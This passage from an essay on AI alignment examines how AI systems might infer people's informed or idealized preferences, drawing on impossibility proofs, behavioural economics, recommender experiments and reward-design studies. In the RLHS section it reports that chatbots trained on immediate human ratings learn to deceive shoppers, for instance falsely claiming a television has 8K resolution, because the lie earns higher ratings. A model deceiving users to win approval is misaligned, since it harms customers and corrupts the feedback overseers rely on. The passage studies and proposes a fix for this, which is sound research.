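
However, Edelman and colleagues distinguish growth from deterioration by appealing to changes that people would endorse "upon reflection and with further deliberation". They also want to identify when one value improves on another from the valuer's own perspective. The new value might correct an error or omission, or reconcile two conflicting values, as respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should give way to tact. These criteria are more informative than a bare appeal to reflection, but they are still conditions on reflection. The obedient wife doesn't value obedience as a means to anything, so this value seems to have the right form. If someone tells her that mutual respect is a more comprehensive value, she can reply that obedience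 is how a wife shows respect.

Edelman and colleagues are open about relying on a norm. They argue that any useful model must take a stance on what values are, and they object that preference models are presented as neutral when they can't be. Their claim that thick models favour no particular vision of flourishing is weaker, because a model that can classify some changes in a person as deterioration will sometimes do so when that person disagrees.

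Their main example replaces some of the hypothetical reflection with actual reflection. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who had wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion, because of the Bible, came to emphasize chances for her to consult trusted mentors or ways to connect the choice with her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

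This procedure lets participants decide what "wiser" means, so the designers don't have to define it. It also produces a record of what people said, which no theory of ideal advisors can offer. But a language model conducted the reflection, and the researchers designed it to draw out the considerations behind people's slogans. The participants who began with the Bible and ended with mentors may have discovered what they cared about all along, or the questions may have led them to a new answer. Participants could find the result fair in either case, and Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

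## Estimating informed preferences from choices and feedback

An AI system can't interview people before every decision, so it usually has to use their past choices and feedback to estimate what they would want. If it could learn people's informed preferences from such data alone, it could also learn from the data which choices were mistakes, and its designers wouldn't need to choose a standard for correcting preferences.

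### Why did she refuse dessert?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which scores what the person might do by how much the person wants it, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good reasoning, biases and lapses. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, then

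$$p(R) = \pi$$

In these terms, idealizing someone's preferences means keeping $R$ and replacing $p$ with a planner that makes no mistakes. To do this, a system must first estimate how much of the person's behaviour comes from $R$ and how much from $p$.

Suppose a woman refuses dessert whenever someone offers it. Using made-up scores, we can construct at least four pairs of a reward function and a planner that fit her behavior.

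| Explanation | Score for eating | Score for refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes dessert | −1 | 1 | She picks the higher score |
| She wants dessert but resists it | 1 | −1 | She picks the higher score, except that a dread of sugar makes her refuse sweet food |
| She pursues the reverse of her goals | 1 | −1 | She picks the lower score |
| She has no goals | 0 | 0 | She refuses dessert whatever the scores are |

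If a diner declines dessert, a helpful assistant would skip the dessert menu if she dislikes dessert, but might encourage her to order if she is resisting something she wants.

Observing a person for longer would not reveal her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already has a complete description of what she would do in every situation, and every possible reward function still fits, because for each one there is a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of reward. The system also has no safe policy to choose. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is at least half that of the worst policy available.

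Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the simplest pair would be the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The pair in which the woman has no goals is very simple by this measure, since a program that describes her behaviour needs only a little more code to specify that she would behave that way whatever she wanted. A pair in which she gets a score of 1 for whatever she does, and maximizes her score, is just as simple. On that description she is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than these two, because it must contain enough information to generate all of that behaviour.

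Simplicity doesn't even distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it. If we define $-p$ as the planner that reverses every score before acting on it, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs.

A realistic description of the woman would be much longer, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Biases can be oddly specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument that realistic pairs are more complex, and they present this as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language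 in which the realistic pair had the shortest description, but they would first have to know which pair was realistic.

A preferentist can reject the implausible explanation that the woman pursues the reverse of her goals without deciding what anyone ought to want, because tending to pursue something is arguably part of wanting it. But that doesn't settle whether she dislikes dessert or is resisting it. If she thinks that one slice of cake will give her diabetes, the system can treat her fear as the result of a factual error. If she knows the facts and still dreads sugar, someone has to decide whether the dread stops her from getting what she wants or is part of what she wants. If the system observed the obedient wife handing over her wages, someone would have to make the same decision about the guilt she feels when she wants to keep them.

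Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which goals people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from observation. Because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions.

We could ask the woman why she refuses, but her answer would just be more behaviour, and we would have to assume that she was sincere and understood herself. A brain scan would provide a kind of evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, but someone would still have to say which processes in her brain were goals and which were errors. Carlsmith doubts that humans have a separate part that contains their ultimate aims.

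When the result appeared, most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that people choose optimally, or that their mistakes are random and less likely the worse they are. On that assumption, a smoker who lights up every day must want to smoke. Other researchers had modelled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. These methods can work well when their assumptions are true. More capable AI doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because the proof already assumes the system predicts behaviour perfectly. Several later projects have instead asked people to judge their own choices, or what an AI system does for them.

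### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Economists have a similar problem, because trivial features of a situation affect what people choose. Many treat these effects as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this practice, which they call preference purification, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

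One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug asked a median price of \$7.12 to sell it back. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at \$3.12. Hardly anyone thinks already having the mug is a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

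Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each of us has an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences about everything, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better for him all things considered. If it doesn't, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it.

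So even if we removed all of Joe's limitations, we might not find a hidden preference between cake and fruit. SuperReasoner could make one up to be consistent, but that would tell us little about Joe. This is a particular problem for thin idealization, which mostly adds information, attention and self-control.

The criticism doesn't apply to every correction. If a household buys exactly the same energy on a more expensive tariff because the tariffs are confusing, Infante and colleagues are willing to call that a mistake. As with the job in Los Angeles, we already know what the household wants.

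Defenders might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system probably evolved later, to help the automatic one with difficult problems, so we have no reason to expect it to have complete preferences of its own. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a different defence by replacing the inner agent with structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever mental processes produced them. This defence avoids the doubtful psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine a price for the mug, since someone could coherently value it at either \$3.12 or \$7.12.

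Sometimes a decision has to be made before the theory is settled. Infante and colleagues discuss a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks were inconsistent. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed estimating how far the patient's answers depart from the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and then removing the departures. Infante and colleagues deny that this corrects an error in the patient's beliefs, since people depart from the theory in the same way when they have just heard the exact probabilities. But they would accept the procedure as what they call regularisation. The physician would be adjusting the data to fit a model she needs, without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along. An AI designer could do the same. This isn't enough for a preferentist who thinks that informed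 preferences make things good for people, because the adjusted preferences come partly from the model.

### Letting people correct themselves

People can sometimes decide for themselves which of their choices was a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage did so with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais that asks for a choice in each of two situations.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
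| Situation 1 | \$500,000 for certain | 10% chance of \$2,500,000, 89% chance of \$500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of \$500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of \$2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer the safer option in Situation 1 and the riskier one in Situation 2, as Savage did at first. These choices conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Let $u$ be the value of \$500,000 and $v$ the value of \$2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. The first choice implies

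$$u > 0.10v + 0.89u, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11u > 0.10v$$

and the second implies $0.10v > 0.11u$. Both can't be true.

Savage rewrote the options as prizes on a hundred lottery tickets and saw that both situations were in effect a choice between \$500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of \$2,500,000. He preferred the \$500,000, so he changed his choice in Situation 2. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage had only added a third preference to two that already conflicted, and then trusted the new one most. Someone else might keep both original choices and give up the theory.

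Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied what ordinary people do in such cases. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, with real money at stake throughout. The participants first looked at six standard principles of rational choice, such as transitivity, and decided whether they wanted choices made for them according to each one. They also saw the opposite of each principle, as a check on whether they would accept any rule an experimenter offered. They then made 33 choices between lotteries picked to tempt them into breaking the principles. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

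Participants accepted the standard principles about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time. But those who accepted a principle were no better at following it. They broke it on 30 per cent of occasions, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't accept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online study with 500 people on the independence principle, the one at stake in Allais's puzzle. Under this principle, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with principles they had accepted.

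| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six principles, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people made some other combination of changes.)

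The laboratory results fit Savage's story quite well. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a principle, they usually decided that the choices had been wrong, but they were more likely to drop the opposite of a principle. The online results are more troubling, because people were just as ready to revise their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people online paid less attention and understood the rules less well. If so, they may have revised their choices only because they had just seen a rule. Better reasoners didn't clearly favour independence either. People who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 27 per cent of conflicts and rejected the principle in 30 per cent. People with below-average scores sided with the principle about twice as often as they rejected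 it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck set a very modest standard by letting participants choose their own principles. They add one assumption, that revised choices better reflect what people want because people make them with more information. This is plausible for someone who overlooked something the first time, but the experiment relies on this assumption without testing it. The experiment also concerns consistency, and the obedient wife's preferences are already consistent.

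### Asking people what they ideally want

Recommendation systems can test more than consistency. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference for new readers. In the main experiment, 6,488 other people reacted to 42 of the articles. The system then recommended one of the remaining ten, which was either the article it predicted they would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or one chosen at random. For 2,504 people in the first two groups, the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who would rather not have,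 and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Among people for whom the two differed | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The system that aimed at ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, and the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted, but felt better off after reading those they ideally wanted. The experiment shows that a system trained on clicks can miss something its users care about, and that asking them one extra question is enough to capture some of it.

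The only idealizing step here is the word "ideally". Nobody gave the readers more information about the articles before asking, so the question seems closer to Lewis's idea of wanting to want something than to a full-information theory. The answers may also reflect what readers think is respectable. A man who says he would ideally read about pensions might feel virtuous after doing so but never change his pension. Khambatta and colleagues couldn't detect this because they asked how people felt straight after reading.

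Even if we could rule that out, enjoyment and the feeling of being better off would still be sincere reactions that point in different directions. Heathwood would presumably give the scandal a good deal of credit, because it is what genuinely attracts people. Khambatta and colleagues side with the ideal preferences, which they take to represent each person's own idea of a better life. That standard is attractive and spares the designers from deciding what everyone should read, but it would also lead a system to recommend articles on wifely duty to the obedient wife.

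According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), decades of psychological research show that people often can't explain their preferences, because they know the result of an intuitive decision but not how they reached it. Stated preferences can therefore supplement, but not replace, evidence from behaviour.

### Rating advice after seeing what comes of it

People also judge AI systems' advice before they know how it will turn out. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters assess a response soon after reading it. If the response is shopping advice, its value depends on what happens after the purchase, which the raters have to predict. The advice itself can make those predictions too optimistic, so training may reward a system for raising false hopes.

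A small calculation shows how. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Let a suitable television be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of the sets is 8K and the customer is 90 per cent sure it is right, the purchase looks as if it is worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

If the chatbot is honest, the customer leaves with nothing, which has a value of 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie. Once the television arrives, the lie has a value of −1 and honesty still has a value of 0, so later ratings favour honesty.

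In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer would decide and how the purchase would turn out, and the rater sees this before giving feedback. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot doesn't get better feedback by distorting the customer's expectations. Another language model served as the rater during training, both for this method and for the standard one.

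They then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about three products. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and they could return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
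|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were about equal. Once people knew what they had bought, satisfaction fell by more than a point with standard training but barely changed with hindsight training. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026. But the incentive behind the fall doesn't depend on the model's size, and a more persuasive chatbot could exploit it more effectively.

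This experiment comes closest of all to the cherry pie case, where learning a fact corrects a preference. But Liang and colleagues told the participants that they needed 8K resolution and scored their decisions accordingly, so everyone knew what counted as a good purchase before the first conversation. Real customers may find out after a month that they never notice the resolution, or come to care about something else. The second rating also came in the same session as the first, so it measures the effect of learning one relevant fact, not of living with a decision. Hindsight wouldn't protect Alice from her assistant, because by the end she is truly satisfied with its influence.

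### Talking a value through

People may not have a settled preference to report until they have thought about the question. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) apply this idea to a system that helps people explain how they want an AI agent to behave. In their main example, a blue agent gathers apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The participant wants the agent to act respectfully, and the system has to learn what the participant means by that.

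1. The system picks a varied set of examples of the agent's behaviour, and the participant explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features matter to the participant and suggests others to consider. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier and longer account of the work, give the example of someone who seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The model might ask whether it also matters that the agent picks up litter or steals apples.
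3. The participant replies, and can revise the earlier explanations.
4. The system asks about the case it finds hardest to classify. If it gives a probability $q$ to "respectful" and $1-q$ to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is $1 - |2q - 1|$, which is 1 when $q$ is 0.5 and only 0.2 when $q$ is 0.9.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on the participant's behalf.

Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo used the system to define respect, and nine others used it for dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid harming someone. Each participant then labelled 50 new cases. The system predicted these labels 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a similar system that collected explanations without the reflective conversation. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a newer model might do better with or without the conversation.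 Participants differed widely in what they counted as respectful, so a model of their average view would have misrepresented many of them.

Blair and colleagues measured accuracy against each participant's own labels and took no view about what respect requires. But the participants labelled the cases after the conversation. Suppose a woman had never thought about litter until the language model mentioned it, and then marked the agent down for leaving litter behind. The system would predict her labels better than one that had never discussed litter with her. As with the interviews behind the moral graph, the conversation might have uncovered an old concern or created a new one, and accuracy would improve by the same amount either way.

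Blair and colleagues themselves say that people in unfamiliar situations construct preferences rather than simply reveal them. If so, the woman may have had no view of littering agents before the conversation. A different list of suggestions might have led her to a different idea of respect, much as the order in which someone reads two books can affect their values. Researchers could test this by giving similar people different suggestions and comparing their labels. Similar labels would be some reason to think that the conversations uncovered views people already held. If the labels differed, the designers would have to decide which suggestions to make.

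### Checking an estimate against what it estimates

Showing people both of their ratings and asking which they stand by would not settle whether their later answers deserve more authority than their earlier ones. It would produce a third answer, given under yet another set of conditions, and someone who doubted the second could doubt the third for the same reasons. The result would still be worth knowing, and a designer should probably take notice if nearly everyone chose the same rating.

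Scientists usually check a measurement by comparing it with the thing it measures. Liang and colleagues could do this because they had decided in advance what a good purchase was. Someone who treats informed preferences only as evidence of well-being can compare them with another measure of it, such as a patient's health five years later. Someone who takes them to constitute well-being has nothing else to check them against, as with Enoch's watch. Researchers can still test whether they have correctly predicted what someone would prefer under conditions C, and the experiments suggest that they can get better at this, but they can't test whether C was the right choice of conditions.

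Suppose the woman who refuses dessert loves cake but dreads sugar, even though she knows the facts about it. If a system simulated an evening on which she ate the cake and came to no harm, she might give that evening a high rating. If it asked what she would ideally want, she might say that she wished she didn't like cake. In a longer conversation, she might decide that sharing a dessert with her friends matters more to her than enjoying the cake or losing her taste for it. Even if the system predicted all three answers perfectly, its designers would still have to choose which one it should act on.
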